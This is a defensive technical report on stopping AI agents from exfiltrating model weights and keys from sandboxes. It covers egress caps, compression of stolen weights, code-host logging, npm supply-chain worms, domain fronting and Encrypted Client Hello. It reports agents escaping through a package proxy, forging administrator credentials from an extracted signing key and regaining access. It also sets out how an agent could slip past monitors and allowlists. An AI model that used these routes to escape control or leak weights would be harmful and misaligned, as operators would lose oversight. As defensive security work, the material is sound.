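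*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April. The company now explicitly names the risk of its own models hacking their way out of its systems. The post does not mention bandwidth caps, which the company had described in 2025 as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. Default blocking moves in the same direction. It leaves fewer exits to cap, but it doesn't limit how much data can go through the exits that remain open.

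### How compression shortens the transfer

The 23 days in the example assume that a thief sends the weights as they are. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much a thief could shrink the weights before sending them. Companies compress models to run them cheaply, so the compressed version has to work immediately, but a thief can accept a copy that needs expensive repair after it arrives.

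The method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. It then treats the remaining errors the same way, up to four times. The thief needs to send only the list and a record of which pattern replaced each group. The thief then rebuilds approximate weights at the receiving end and trains the model a little more to recover the lost quality.

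The researchers tested this on two small open models, Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 7 billion. They measured quality mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | none | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
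| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | none | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The best result is the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which lost only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The exam score understates the damage, because the model's average error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69. This means it typically assigned about a third less probability to the correct next piece of text than before. A thief might well accept that loss, though it is somewhat more than the "minimal trade-offs" described in the paper's abstract.

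The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits. But its repair training used only 50 million tokens (pieces of text) rather than a billion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of less training. The researchers suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that Meta's Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not fully evaluate the compressed model.

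If a trillion-parameter model could be compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, its weights would fit in 144 GB. Transferring them at 1 MB per second would take 40 hours instead of 23 days. At 0.1 bits per parameter, the level suggested for Llama-3-70B, it would take three and a half hours. Nobody has shown either level of compression for a model of this size, but an operator who relies on the 23-day figure is assuming that neither is possible. The saving is smaller if the operator already stores the model in compressed form. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 500 GB and need nearly six days to transfer, so compressing them to 1.15 bits makes the transfer only about three and a half times faster.

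The paper's own example is a 1.8-trillion-parameter model behind a public service. An attacker has broken into the servers and smuggles the weights out inside ordinary responses to accounts it controls. The time in days is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The researchers set N at no more than 200,000, s at no more than a tenth and c at 1/32.

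At the top of these ranges, a service that sends only text would take 6,000 days to leak the uncompressed weights, or 188 days if they were compressed 32-fold. If each user also receives one image a day, compression cuts the time from 118 days to less than 4. Adding half an hour of audio cuts it from 6 days to about four and a half hours. But 32-fold compression exceeds the strongest setting in the Qwen2 tests, at which the smaller model lost 8 points. At the better-supported 14-fold, the service with text and images would take eight or nine days.

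Faster transfer also reduces the chance of getting caught. If the defender detects the theft with probability p each day, the thief succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

Brown and colleagues assume that p is 0.1%. With monitoring that weak, the theft with images succeeds 89% of the time without compression and more than 99% of the time with it. If p were 5%, the uncompressed theft would almost always fail, but the compressed one would still succeed 83% of the time. Compression therefore matters most to operators with decent monitoring. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out two things that would help the defender: a busier attacker may be easier to detect, and compressing a large model takes computation on the compromised servers, which other monitoring might pick up.

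Training a model to make its weights harder to compress raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%, so an operator can't do much to keep the payload large.

### Choosing the rate

To choose a cap, an operator can turn the first formula around:

permitted rate = smallest useful payload ÷ time the theft should take

The calculation should use the payload's compressed size. For 144 GB to take at least 180 days to leave, outbound traffic would have to be capped at about 9 kB per second. That cap allows roughly 800 MB a day, or more than 260,000 pages of plain text, which could be enough for an internal research group.

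The condition in the SL5 draft wouldn't suit a large public service. Brown and colleagues assume about 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That comes to 3 TB a day, more than the full weights of the trillion-parameter model. A cap just high enough for that traffic, about 35 MB per second, would let the uncompressed weights leave in 16 hours and the compressed ones in little more than an hour. Compressing the responses would allow a lower cap, but the condition would still fail by a wide margin. The draft is meant for an AI company that uses its best model mainly to automate its own research.

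### The case for caps

Weight theft can be fast, intermediate or slow. A fast theft ends before people can respond, for example because thousands of servers each leak a small piece at once. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives people time to notice and stop it. A slow one takes so long that newer models have replaced the stolen one before the theft is complete. A moderate cap on outbound data turns a fast theft into an intermediate one, which monitoring then has to detect in time for people to stop it. A very low cap can make the theft slow even if nobody detects it.

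Year-old weights are worth much less to a competitor who wants the best model on the market. Age matters less if the concern is misuse, because a model that could help with a serious attack today could still help with one in two years, although defences may have improved by then. An operator worried about misuse should therefore rely more on the extra time a slow transfer gives for detection than on the weights becoming outdated.

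### Sharing the allowance with legitimate traffic

The bare formula assumes that the agent has the whole allowance, but legitimate output uses it too. This partly helps the defender, because an agent that took all of it would crowd out normal responses, and someone would notice that the service had stopped working. If the agent can take only a tenth without disrupting the service, the theft takes ten times as long as the formula predicts.

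The cap has to allow for peak traffic, so much of it is unused at other times. Suppose the cap is 1 MB per second and traffic averages 0.3 MB per second. The spare capacity is about 60 GB a day, enough to carry the compressed weights out in two and a half days without delaying any legitimate responses. A second limit on the daily total, set slightly above a busy day's traffic, would remove much of this spare capacity. An agent could still hide data within legitimate responses, unless the operator checks the model's outputs for hidden data.

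### Counting every exit

When each exit has its own limit, the total rate still grows with the number of exits. If n exits each allow R bytes per second, together they allow n × R. A thousand sandboxes, each capped at 1 MB per second, could together send 2 TB in 33 minutes if the agents in them could reach the weights and divide up the work. The operator therefore needs a cap at a point through which all of this traffic must pass.

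The best place to cap outgoing data is usually close to the weights. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that produce images or voice and send the finished output to users. The link from those servers then needs to carry only the language model's output, so its cap can be far lower than a cap on the company's internet connection.

This calculation can fail if it misses an exit. On July 9, an agent went out through OpenAI's package proxy, and a cap on the direct route alone would not have limited it.

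### Small secrets under any cap

Lowering the cap from 1 MB to 10 kB per second adds years to the theft of uncompressed weights, but only about three milliseconds to the theft of a 32-byte key. Stretching the theft of that key to a full day would require a cap of 32 bytes a day, which is less than the headers of an ordinary web request and too little for any useful network connection.

Leaking a small secret can also cause a lot of damage. OpenAI found that an earlier ExploitGym run had led to a key being extracted to an external site. Its package proxy used that key to sign credentials, and agents had read it on the proxy and forged administrator credentials with it. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had stored and used it to regain administrator access. A signing key is a few kilobytes at most, so no workable volume limit would have prevented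 any of this.

A stolen key can defeat even a cap that works perfectly. If the key opens a storage account that holds a backup of the weights, an outsider can download them from there, and the 2 TB never cross the capped link. An operator sizing a payload should therefore check what each credential within the agent's reach opens, and treat the credential itself as the payload if it gives access to the weights by another route. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk because they may expire before anyone can use them. A research finding can also fit on a page, but it can't be revoked once someone has read it.

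## What logs can tell apart at code hosts and package registries

A stolen key fits in a single request, so it can leave through any service on the allowlist. It then matters who receives the key, but a list of host names can't determine that. Millions of customers share a code host such as GitHub. Each has a tenant (its own account or area within the service), but they all use the same few host names. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes an allowlist of domain names for AI agents, with wildcards for subdomains. Such a list can permit a code host, but it can't permit only one customer's repositories there.

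### Two pushes to one code host

Suppose an agent pushes its finished work to the organisation's repository over HTTPS. Another agent, also using HTTPS, pushes the same number of bytes to a stranger's repository on the same code host, with a credential that works for that repository.

| Record | Push to the organisation's repository | Push to a stranger's repository |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup log | Code host's domain | Same |
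| Flow log | Code host's address, port 443, bytes sent | Same |
| Server name in the TLS handshake | Code host's domain | Same |
| Proxy log without decryption | Domain and port | Same |
| Proxy log with decryption | URL with the organisation's name | URL with the stranger's name |
| Organisation's audit log | An entry, if the log covers pushes | No entry |

The two pushes first differ in the decrypted URL, which contains the names of the repository and its owner. But a push over SSH, another encrypted protocol, has no URL for a web proxy to read, and some interfaces use the same URL for every request and put the target in the request body. An operator who relies on URLs has to block SSH pushes, and either block those interfaces or log their request bodies too.

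The push to the stranger's repository is missing from the organisation's audit log because the event belongs to another tenant. An analyst can use this gap without decrypting traffic. If the network logs show 5 MB going to the code host at 14:02 and the audit log has no push around that time, the data may have gone to another tenant or through a function that the audit log doesn't cover. The comparison takes work because agents also upload comments and attachments, and it won't reveal a few stolen bytes inside a genuine push.

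A repository in the organisation's own account can still be public, which means anyone can read it, and its URL looks just like a private one's.

### Installing, publishing and asking for packages

An agent downloads files from a package registry to install software and uploads files to publish a package that anyone can fetch. The JavaScript registry npm uses one host for both. Without decryption, an analyst can only infer publishing from byte counts, because more data goes out than comes back. Decrypted requests show the method and path, which identify publishing directly. Python's registry has a separate host for uploads, so an ordinary allowlist can omit that host.

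A build machine that publishes packages as part of its job is harder to monitor. In May 2026, attackers got malware into the build system of TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript packages. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the malware took a short-lived credential from the build machine's memory and used it to publish 84 package versions. The build's publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. The machine and the destination were both normal for publishing, so network logs alone would have shown little sign of the attack. But comparing the build log with the registry's records would have revealed 84 releases that no publishing step had made.

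Even a request to read something sends some information out, because the client chooses what to request. A free choice among a million existing packages carries at most about 20 bits. A made-up name can carry more, and the registry receives it even if no such package exists. A package proxy passes this information on if it forwards unknown names to the public registry, but not if it answers only from its own stock.

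### The ATT&CK entries and their detection advice

*Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, covers attackers who send data out through a legitimate service. A separate entry covers code repositories. Popular services give attackers cover because machines on the network probably contact them already, and the firewall may allow that traffic. Encryption gives attackers further protection.

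The entry's two remedies don't fit a coding agent well. A web proxy can block unauthorised services, but here the code host is authorised. Data loss prevention software detects and blocks sensitive uploads from web browsers, while coding agents mostly work from the command line.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration to Code Repository* (2025) combines network records with records from the machine. It suggests looking for programs that read sensitive files and then upload to a code host, for files packed into an archive just before an upload, and for pushes outside developers' working hours. These signs are better suited to catching an intruder on an office computer than a coding agent, which reads many files and then runs Git as part of its job, and may well work at night. The advice becomes more useful if the operator narrows "sensitive" to directories that the agent's task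 never requires.

The strategy's adjustable settings cover domains, volumes, hours and applications, but not the receiving account, so these rules would not distinguish between the two pushes in the table. MITRE ATT&CK also recommends checking audit logs for accounts that upload, create or copy files unusually often. Elastic has a similar working rule, *GitHub Exfiltration via High Number of Repository Clones by User*, which raises an alert when one user clones, or copies, repositories 25 or more times. It could catch someone copying an organisation's repositories in bulk, but it counts only clones, so it would miss a single push to a stranger's account.

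### The Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks

Since August 2025, human attackers have repeatedly used automated malware to collect stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories. These attacks are evidence of what this kind of leak looks like in the records, but not of how often an AI agent would try it.

Nx is a build tool with about six million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published versions that searched each machine for credentials and posted them in a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) describes the network trace as calls to GitHub's ordinary API host, with paths for creating a repository and writing a file. A proxy that didn't decrypt these calls would have logged only the host name. But the security log of the victim's GitHub account recorded the repository's creation, and the official advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c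 nx*, tells users to search for it there.

*Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (McCarty, 2025) reports that the first malicious version appeared at 6:32 pm, a user raised the alarm at 8:30 pm, and npm removed the affected versions at 10:44 pm. The packages lacked the signature that Nx's build system normally adds, and *S1ngularity*, the project's own account by Strumpflohner, credits the missing signature for the detection. GitHub disabled the repositories the next morning, after about eight hours of exposure. GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of the repositories, and half of those secrets still worked when it checked.

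Attackers then used stolen GitHub credentials to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 5,500 such repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. The code was already on GitHub, so this step sent none of it out of the victims' networks. Even perfect egress telemetry would not have recorded the change, which only GitHub's own log could show.

The Shai-Hulud worm followed in September, using stolen publishing credentials to infect its victims' other packages. GitHub learned of it on September 14 (The Record, *CISA urges orgs to review software after 'Shai-Hulud' supply chain compromise*). Two days later, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages. By September 23 the total had passed 500, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). This version also sent secrets to an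 outside address, which soon hit a rate limit. GitGuardian found that the next version sent them straight to GitHub repositories. A permitted service was therefore more reliable for the attackers, as well as harder to notice.

The security company Aikido flagged that next version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, at about 3:16 am UTC on November 24, according to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*. The worm was creating roughly 1,000 repositories of stolen data every half hour, and Wiz eventually collected more than 30,000 of them (*Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, 2025). Only 23% of infections were on developers' machines, and many of the others were on automated build runners, which are more like an agent's sandbox.

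If the malware found no GitHub credentials on a machine, it used an earlier victim's credentials to post the new victim's data in the earlier victim's account. An organisation could search its own repositories and audit log, find nothing, and still have lost its secrets. Wiz notes that a company would need the whole collection of leaked data to be sure. A decrypting proxy could have shown the unfamiliar account's name during the upload.

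### The attacks of 2026

The attacks continued in 2026 and became faster. *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) reports that an outside researcher spotted the malicious TanStack packages within 20 minutes, but the attackers had published them in only six. Akamai (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for that wave. Eight days later, another wave produced 639 malicious versions in about an hour.

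ChainDrop appeared in August. Unit 42 (2026) counted more than 400 infected packages and found 453 public repositories across five accounts that matched the worm's pattern. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports a much higher package count from Aikido. The worm also had its own server for stolen data, with GitHub as a fallback, so blocking the server's domain would not have contained it.

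Two attacks in the autumn relied on outside servers instead. In October, malicious build jobs reached tens of thousands of repositories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026). In November, Aikido found a campaign that had taken over 4,837 GitHub accounts and stolen secrets through more than 1,800 repositories. A narrow allowlist on the build machines would have blocked both attacks' uploads. But Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the November attackers reversed their changes within a minute and deleted the job and its logs, often leaving only a skipped number in the job history. An organisation that wants to keep these records has to copy them elsewhere almost immediately.

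None of these accounts mentions a first warning from a victim's network logs. The first to notice, where identified, were users, security companies or outside researchers, who could inspect the packages and repositories because they were public. An agent that pushed a secret to a stranger's private repository would leave no public evidence, so the short detection times are a poor guide to how soon anyone would notice the push.

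### The defender's choices and what they cost

An operator who decrypts traffic at the proxy can allow only URLs that contain the organisation's name. This rule distinguishes the two pushes in the table before any data leaves. However, decryption creates certificate risks, and someone has to update the rules whenever the service changes its URLs.

With tenant restrictions, the customer's proxy adds a header naming the permitted organisation to each request, and the service refuses requests from accounts outside that organisation. The proxy must decrypt traffic to add the header, and the service must support the feature, often only on its business plans. The restrictions don't limit where a permitted account can write, so the operator still has to stop that account from creating public repositories or pushing to outside ones.

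Audit-log feeds don't require decryption, and they record changes that involve almost no traffic, such as making a repository public. They take up storage and analysts' time, and they cover only the organisation's own tenant. A feed from the build service can cover some of what they miss. GitHub (2026) is previewing a tool that logs all outbound traffic from automated build jobs, and plans to add blocking. The company presents the tool as a way to notice secrets being sent to a new domain, so a job that writes to an outsider's repository on GitHub itself could still look normal.

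A read-only mirror is an internal copy that agents can fetch packages or code from but can't upload to. If an operator fills the mirror in advance and blocks the public registry, this prevents the agent from publishing packages and masks its requests, as Lampson proposed, but limits it to the packages already in the mirror.

Mirrors can also preserve malware. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* traced about 5% of the worm's late infections to private registries and caches that kept serving packages npm had already removed, so the operator has to copy removals as well as additions. Delaying additions helps keep malware out. The malicious Nx versions were available for about four hours, and GitHub's automatic update tool now waits by default until a release is three days old.

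Restricting request types takes less work than running a full mirror. A rule that allows downloads and refuses uploads stops an agent from publishing packages. For Git, the rule has to check the path as well as the method, because fetching code over HTTPS also involves POST requests, the type that normally sends data. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recommends blocking every route on a package proxy that a build client never uses, such as the administration and token-refresh routes. The July escape through OpenAI's package proxy used a token-refresh route.

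For a sandbox that only installs software and writes code, the strongest of these options is a mirror filled in advance, combined with a single reviewed route for submitting the code. When agents need the open registry, URL rules are more useful than alerts, which arrive after the push. Audit feeds are useful in both cases, because neither mirrors nor URL rules show how a stolen credential is used elsewhere.

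### A baseline for the package proxy

GitLab calls a package proxy's normal traffic "monotonous". Connections are short, downloads are small, and most requests succeed. GitLab suggests alerts for four departures from this pattern, some of which are likely to cause many more false alarms than others.

| Departure | Likely harmless cause |
|---|---|
| Connection that stays open | Large package or slow network |
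| Bulk data moving outward | Build job that stores its results on the proxy |
| Run of requests for missing packages | Misspelt, private or withdrawn packages |
| Call to an administration route | None for an ordinary build client |

The last alert produces almost no false alarms, because a build client has no reason to administer the proxy. Requests for missing packages are less clear evidence when they come from an AI agent than from an ordinary build job, since language models sometimes make up package names. An analyst can check whether the names resemble real packages and whether the agent then installs something similar. The right threshold for bulk data depends on the payload, and machine-learning software makes downloads much larger than GitLab's description implies. An operator whose agents install such software needs a baseline from its own sandboxes.

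GitLab also advises limiting the proxy's outbound connections to the registries it serves. This makes the proxy's traffic easy to check, because any attempt to reach another address is suspicious, whichever sandbox caused it. An alert on such attempts would be strong against the persistent agents of July, but it would miss an adversarial agent that makes only a few successful requests for real packages.

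### What content inspection catches

The remaining option is to examine the data itself. Many services issue credentials in a recognisable format, so a program can search decrypted uploads for them. It can also search for exact copies of confidential files. This works well against a careless agent that commits a configuration file containing a password, whichever tenant would receive the data.

A matcher of this kind checks whether a known string *s* appears in the traffic. If the sender first applies a reversible transformation *f*, the traffic contains *f*(*s*) instead, and the receiver recovers *s*. The matcher finds *s* only if *f* is among the transformations it checks for. The Nx malware applied a simple encoding to its data before uploading it, and GitGuardian decoded the data to count the secrets. An inspection tool could also decode it, but only after someone had added that step.

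Encryption removes this option, since the tool would need the attacker's key. ChainDrop encrypted what it stole, and Unit 42 concluded that a capture of its network traffic could prove that data had left and indicate how much, but could not be used to recover the content. A tool can still flag data that looks random, but compressed packages and images look random too, and ordinary code contains checksums and other random-looking strings, so a 32-byte key is hard to pick out.

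Inspection tools can also skip files. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (2026) reports on another attack on npm and GitHub, which JFrog's researchers described. The malicious files were around 13 MB each, and GitHub's code search didn't index them. The researchers saw the files' contents only after fetching the stored data directly.

False alarms limit how strict the inspection can be. According to GitHub, npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day and scans every version for malware, and a person confirms each detection before the company acts. Without that confirmation, a false-alarm rate of 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. An organisation's agents produce far fewer uploads, so a person could review every one that contains unreadable data, though this would delay legitimate work.

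Operators can also monitor the machine before the data is encoded or encrypted. Elastic (2026), which mapped its detection rules to the Hugging Face intrusion, notes that the agents' packed data is difficult to triage without another model. One of its rules instead looks for an AI program that encodes or splits data just before using the network. Harmless programs also compress data before sending it, and Elastic doesn't claim to cover agent software built to evade its rules. But the operator may still see on the machine which file the program read, which the encrypted upload doesn't show.

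## Domain fronting and encrypted server names

Comparing tenants on a code host only helps if the log records the right host, and domain fronting can make it record the wrong one. In domain fronting, a client puts one site's name where the network can see it and a different site's name inside the encrypted request. A log that keeps only the visible name then records a destination that the data never reached.

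Domain fronting relies on content networks, companies whose servers deliver many customers' websites from shared addresses. Suppose allowed.example is on a sandbox's allowlist, hidden.example is not, and both use the same content network. A client normally sends the same site name in the DNS query, the TLS handshake and the Host header, a line of the encrypted request that a shared server uses to identify the site the client wants. In a fronted request, the query and the handshake contain allowed.example, but the Host header contains hidden.example. The content network's server decrypts the request, reads the header and passes the request to hidden.example.

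The name lookup log, the flow log and the log of a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic are consistent, so an analyst can't find the error by comparing them. The owner of allowed.example has no record of the request either, because it never reaches that site.

Fronting hides where data goes but not how much is sent, so a bandwidth cap works as usual, although *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) classes fronting as a covert channel.

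### From avoiding censorship to espionage

*Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting* (Fifield, Lan and colleagues, 2015) presented the technique as a way around national censorship. A censor who can't distinguish fronted requests from ordinary ones has to let them through or block the visible site for everyone. If that site is important enough, blocking it does more damage than the censor will accept.

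By then, three circumvention tools used fronting. The version built for Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, carried about 11,500 GB over three cloud services in April 2015 and cost roughly $1,900. Part of that cost is an estimate, because one service was free under a research grant. Downloads took about three times as long as usual, but fronting added only about 2.4% more data, which would barely show against a volume baseline. Content networks forward requests only to their own customers, so whoever runs the hidden site needs an account there and pays for the traffic. The provider could trace a fronted leak to that account, but the sandbox's operator can't see the account.

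Intruders adopted the technique too. MITRE ATT&CK's *Proxy* (2020) records that APT29, which Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence, used Tor's fronting software to hide the destination of traffic to its control servers.

### The closures, and what remains possible

A content network can stop fronting by refusing requests in which the two names differ. *Measuring CDNs susceptible to Domain Fronting* (Subramani, Perdisci and Skafidas, 2023) reports that Google and Amazon did this in 2018 and Microsoft in November 2022. A personal blog post, *Domain Fronting*, dates Microsoft's block to January 8, 2024. The two dates may mark different stages of the same change.

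Fastly's block on domain fronting is harder to date. Fifield and colleagues found in 2015 that Fastly already refused requests with mismatched names, though its check had a gap. In 2023, Subramani and colleagues found that fronting was still possible there.

Subramani and colleagues tested 30 content networks using pairs of sites that each network served. They fetched a file from one site normally, fetched it again with the other site's name in the handshake, and confirmed that the other site didn't have the same file. Fronting worked on 22 of the 30 networks. More recently, *CensorLess* (2026) found that it still worked on one cloud platform, despite the large providers' moves to block it. An operator therefore shouldn't count a provider's announcement that it has blocked fronting as a control.

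Comparing names at the provider doesn't fix a related weakness. Some filters approve a site's name when the client looks it up, then allow any connection to the returned address. If many sites share that address, approving one approves them all. In *Domain Decoupling Attack*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) probed about 1.07 million domains to measure how common this sharing is. For 84.6% of them, the server at the domain's address returned a different site's content when a client asked for that site by name. The handshake and the request name the same site in these connections, so the provider has no mismatch to refuse.

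That figure measures how often the opportunity exists, not how often a filter fails, because the scan did not pass through a filter. All the probes came from a single location.

### What each kind of filter sees

The table compares three set-ups, again with allowed.example on the allowlist and hidden.example at the same address.

| Traffic from the sandbox | Filter by address | Filter by server name | Decrypting proxy |
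|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request to the allowed site | Permitted address | Allowed name | Allowed name in handshake and request |
| Fronted request to the hidden site | Permitted address | Allowed name | Allowed name in handshake, hidden name in request |
| Request that names the hidden site openly | Permitted address | Hidden name | Hidden name in handshake and request |

The address filter can't separate any of these. In Wang and colleagues' data, the busiest address served 16,985 domains, so permitting it for one site would also open thousands of others. The two address-based firewalls in their laboratory tests could block the hidden site only by blocking the allowed one too.

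A server-name filter handles the open request correctly. In the same tests, a tool that read the handshake dropped connections to the hidden site and left the allowed site reachable. But such a filter cannot distinguish a fronted request from an ordinary one, so it permits the request and logs it under the wrong name.

Only the decrypting proxy can read both names. Fifield and colleagues originally designed fronting against a censor that could not decrypt TLS without being exposed by ordinary certificate checks. That assumption fails in a sandbox, where the operator can install its own certificate. Blocking is also less disruptive for the operator than for a censor, because it affects a few agents rather than a whole country.

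### Comparing the names

Let L be the name the client looked up, S the name in the handshake and H the name in the decrypted request. A connection passes if

S = H and S ∈ N(L)

where N(L) is the set of names that approving L was meant to permit, usually just L and its aliases. Fronting fails the first test. Reusing an approved address for another site passes the first test but fails the second. Wang and colleagues found that none of the tools they examined made the second comparison, although an analyst can make it afterwards by joining the lookup log to the connection log. That join is imperfect because a client can reuse an answer from its own cache without a new lookup, and some resolvers, such as Amazon's, don't log repeat queries.

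Some mismatches between S and H are harmless. A browser may reuse one connection for several sites that share a certificate, and a provider may allow mismatches between sites with the same owner. An operator with an allowlist can avoid most of these false alarms by refusing requests whose H is not on the list. A mismatch between two allowed sites then matters little, since the agent could have contacted either one openly.

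Without decryption, an analyst has to rely on traffic patterns, such as how long connections last. Fifield and colleagues compared ten minutes of ordinary encrypted traffic to Google, from a laboratory with about 4,000 users, with four and a half hours of fronted Tor traffic. They found that 60% of the fronted connections lasted at least five minutes, compared with 13% of the ordinary ones. An alert at five minutes would flag about 130 of every 1,000 harmless connections. The 60% figure is also weak evidence because it comes from only ten connections.

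*Assessing and Exploiting Domain Name Misinformation* (Anderson and McGrew, 2023) describes earlier work that trained classifiers to detect Tor's fronted traffic from features such as timing and packet headers. Such a classifier learns the traffic patterns of one program, so an adversarial agent could evade it by writing a different program.

### How Encrypted Client Hello hides the name

Domain fronting shows an observer a false server name, whereas Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which became an internet standard in March 2026, encrypts the real one. In the specification by Rescorla and colleagues, a provider publishes an encryption key, normally through DNS. The client uses the key to encrypt its real ClientHello, including the server name, and puts it inside an outer ClientHello that shows only a public name belonging to the provider. The server decrypts the inner ClientHello and continues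 the connection with the real site. An observer can tell which provider the client contacted, but not which of the sites that share the key.

HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol, doesn't hide the server name by itself. Its first packet is encrypted, but anyone who captures it can work out the key from one of its fields and a published constant, as *Site names in QUIC connections and a report of forged-packet blocking* (2026) explains. A filter that can't decode these packets should block HTTP/3, and most clients will then fall back to an older version.

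Many clients support ECH, but few servers do. Cloudflare's *Encrypted Client Hello* (2023) announced it for all of the company's plans that September, and the major browsers followed within weeks. Moon (2026), in *Google deploys support for Encrypted Client Hello on Android 17*, reported its arrival on phones in August. Niere, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in Censorship Circumvention*, checked the million most popular sites every day from November 2024 to April 2025. The number offering ECH fell from almost 180,000 to around 150,000, and on any day at most ten of them were outside Cloudflare.

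That count is more than a year old, but the gap had not closed by October 2026. TechRadar's *FBI tip line and veterans crisis site among 350 federal web addresses* reports a letter in which US senator Ron Wyden said Amazon Web Services still did not support ECH. An operator can check its exposure by looking up which domains on its allowlist publish an ECH key.

### What the operator loses

With ECH, a connection to a forbidden site shows only the provider's public name, so a blocklist lets it through, but an allowlist refuses it unless someone has listed that name. An operator might list the name to restore access to one permitted site, but this would open every site that shares it. In laboratory tests by Wang and colleagues, a rule based on the address or on the presence of ECH also blocked the permitted site.

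Even the public name is reliable only if the server verifies it, which the standard leaves optional. Niere and colleagues found that Cloudflare's servers required the correct public name, while the few other deployments they tested accepted a wrong one. If the server doesn't check, a client can show an allowed name and reach another site, as in domain fronting.

The operator keeps some evidence, because a client usually needs a DNS query to get the key. A resolver under the operator's control records the real name and can remove the key from its answer. This works on ordinary software, but an adversarial agent may already have the key, since the standard allows clients to have one configured in advance.

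A decrypting proxy doesn't depend on the client's cooperation. Rescorla and colleagues write that a proxy without ECH support answers as if the client had requested the public name. If the client trusts the proxy's certificate for that name, it can retry without ECH and reveal the real server name. Otherwise the connection fails. The standard also suggests that companies can disable ECH by policy on the machines they manage, but an agent that can run its own software doesn't have to follow that policy.

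### Privacy on other people's networks

The privacy case for ECH is strong. Without it, an internet provider or a hostile Wi-Fi network can record that someone contacted the FBI's tip site, even though it can't read the tip. Wyden's letter lists 350 federal web addresses that use content networks without ECH, including a hotline for complaints about the Department of Homeland Security and the veterans' crisis service. ECH hides such a visit only if the person's DNS queries are also encrypted, as TechRadar notes.

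Server names help defenders block malicious sites and reconstruct a leak afterwards. When ECH encrypts those names, schools and companies lose that help on devices they don't manage, where they can't install a certificate. Governments that censor the web lose it too, and Russia has blocked Cloudflare's ECH since November 2024. Niere and colleagues found that Russia blocks a connection only if it contains both the ECH extension and Cloudflare's public name, so a network can block one provider's ECH without breaking every browser that sends the extension.

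For AI sandboxes, the case for inspecting traffic hardly conflicts with the case for Encrypted Client Hello (ECH). The operator owns the machine and can use its own certificate to inspect the machine's traffic without weakening anyone's privacy on a public network. The risks of decryption are a reason to protect the proxy's private key well, but they don't justify opposing ECH elsewhere.

### How much this matters for a sandboxed agent

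The risk is large if the filter relies on the visible name. GitHub's agent firewall doesn't decrypt traffic in its default mode, so it can't compare that name with the one in the request. An allowlist of 71 or 205 domains probably includes several on content networks. If one of those networks still accepts fronting, an agent can use an allowed domain on it to reach any of the network's other customers that accept data, and only permitted traffic will appear in the log. Removing unneeded domains and using an internal package mirror both leave fewer content networks within the agent's reach.

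The risk is small if a decrypting proxy opens every outside connection itself. The proxy takes the name from the decrypted request, checks it against the allowlist, looks up its address and puts the same name in its own handshake. The request for hidden.example then fails like any other request for a forbidden site. This check doesn't stop the agent from using someone else's account on an allowed service.

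Decryption alone doesn't guarantee this protection. Some proxies might decrypt traffic for the log but still use the server name in the handshake to decide what to permit, so an operator should check which name the rule uses. Operators also often exempt domains from decryption when a program won't accept the proxy's certificate. For those domains, the proxy can again filter only by server name, and fronting may work through any that are on a content network.

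## Setting volume and rate thresholds against a slow leak

Even when a log records every destination correctly, the operator has to decide how much traffic is too much. A low-and-slow agent sends small amounts of data over a long time so that no single period looks unusual. An alert that checks one period at a time has to distinguish those small amounts from normal variation in the traffic the agent's work produces.

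### Building the baseline

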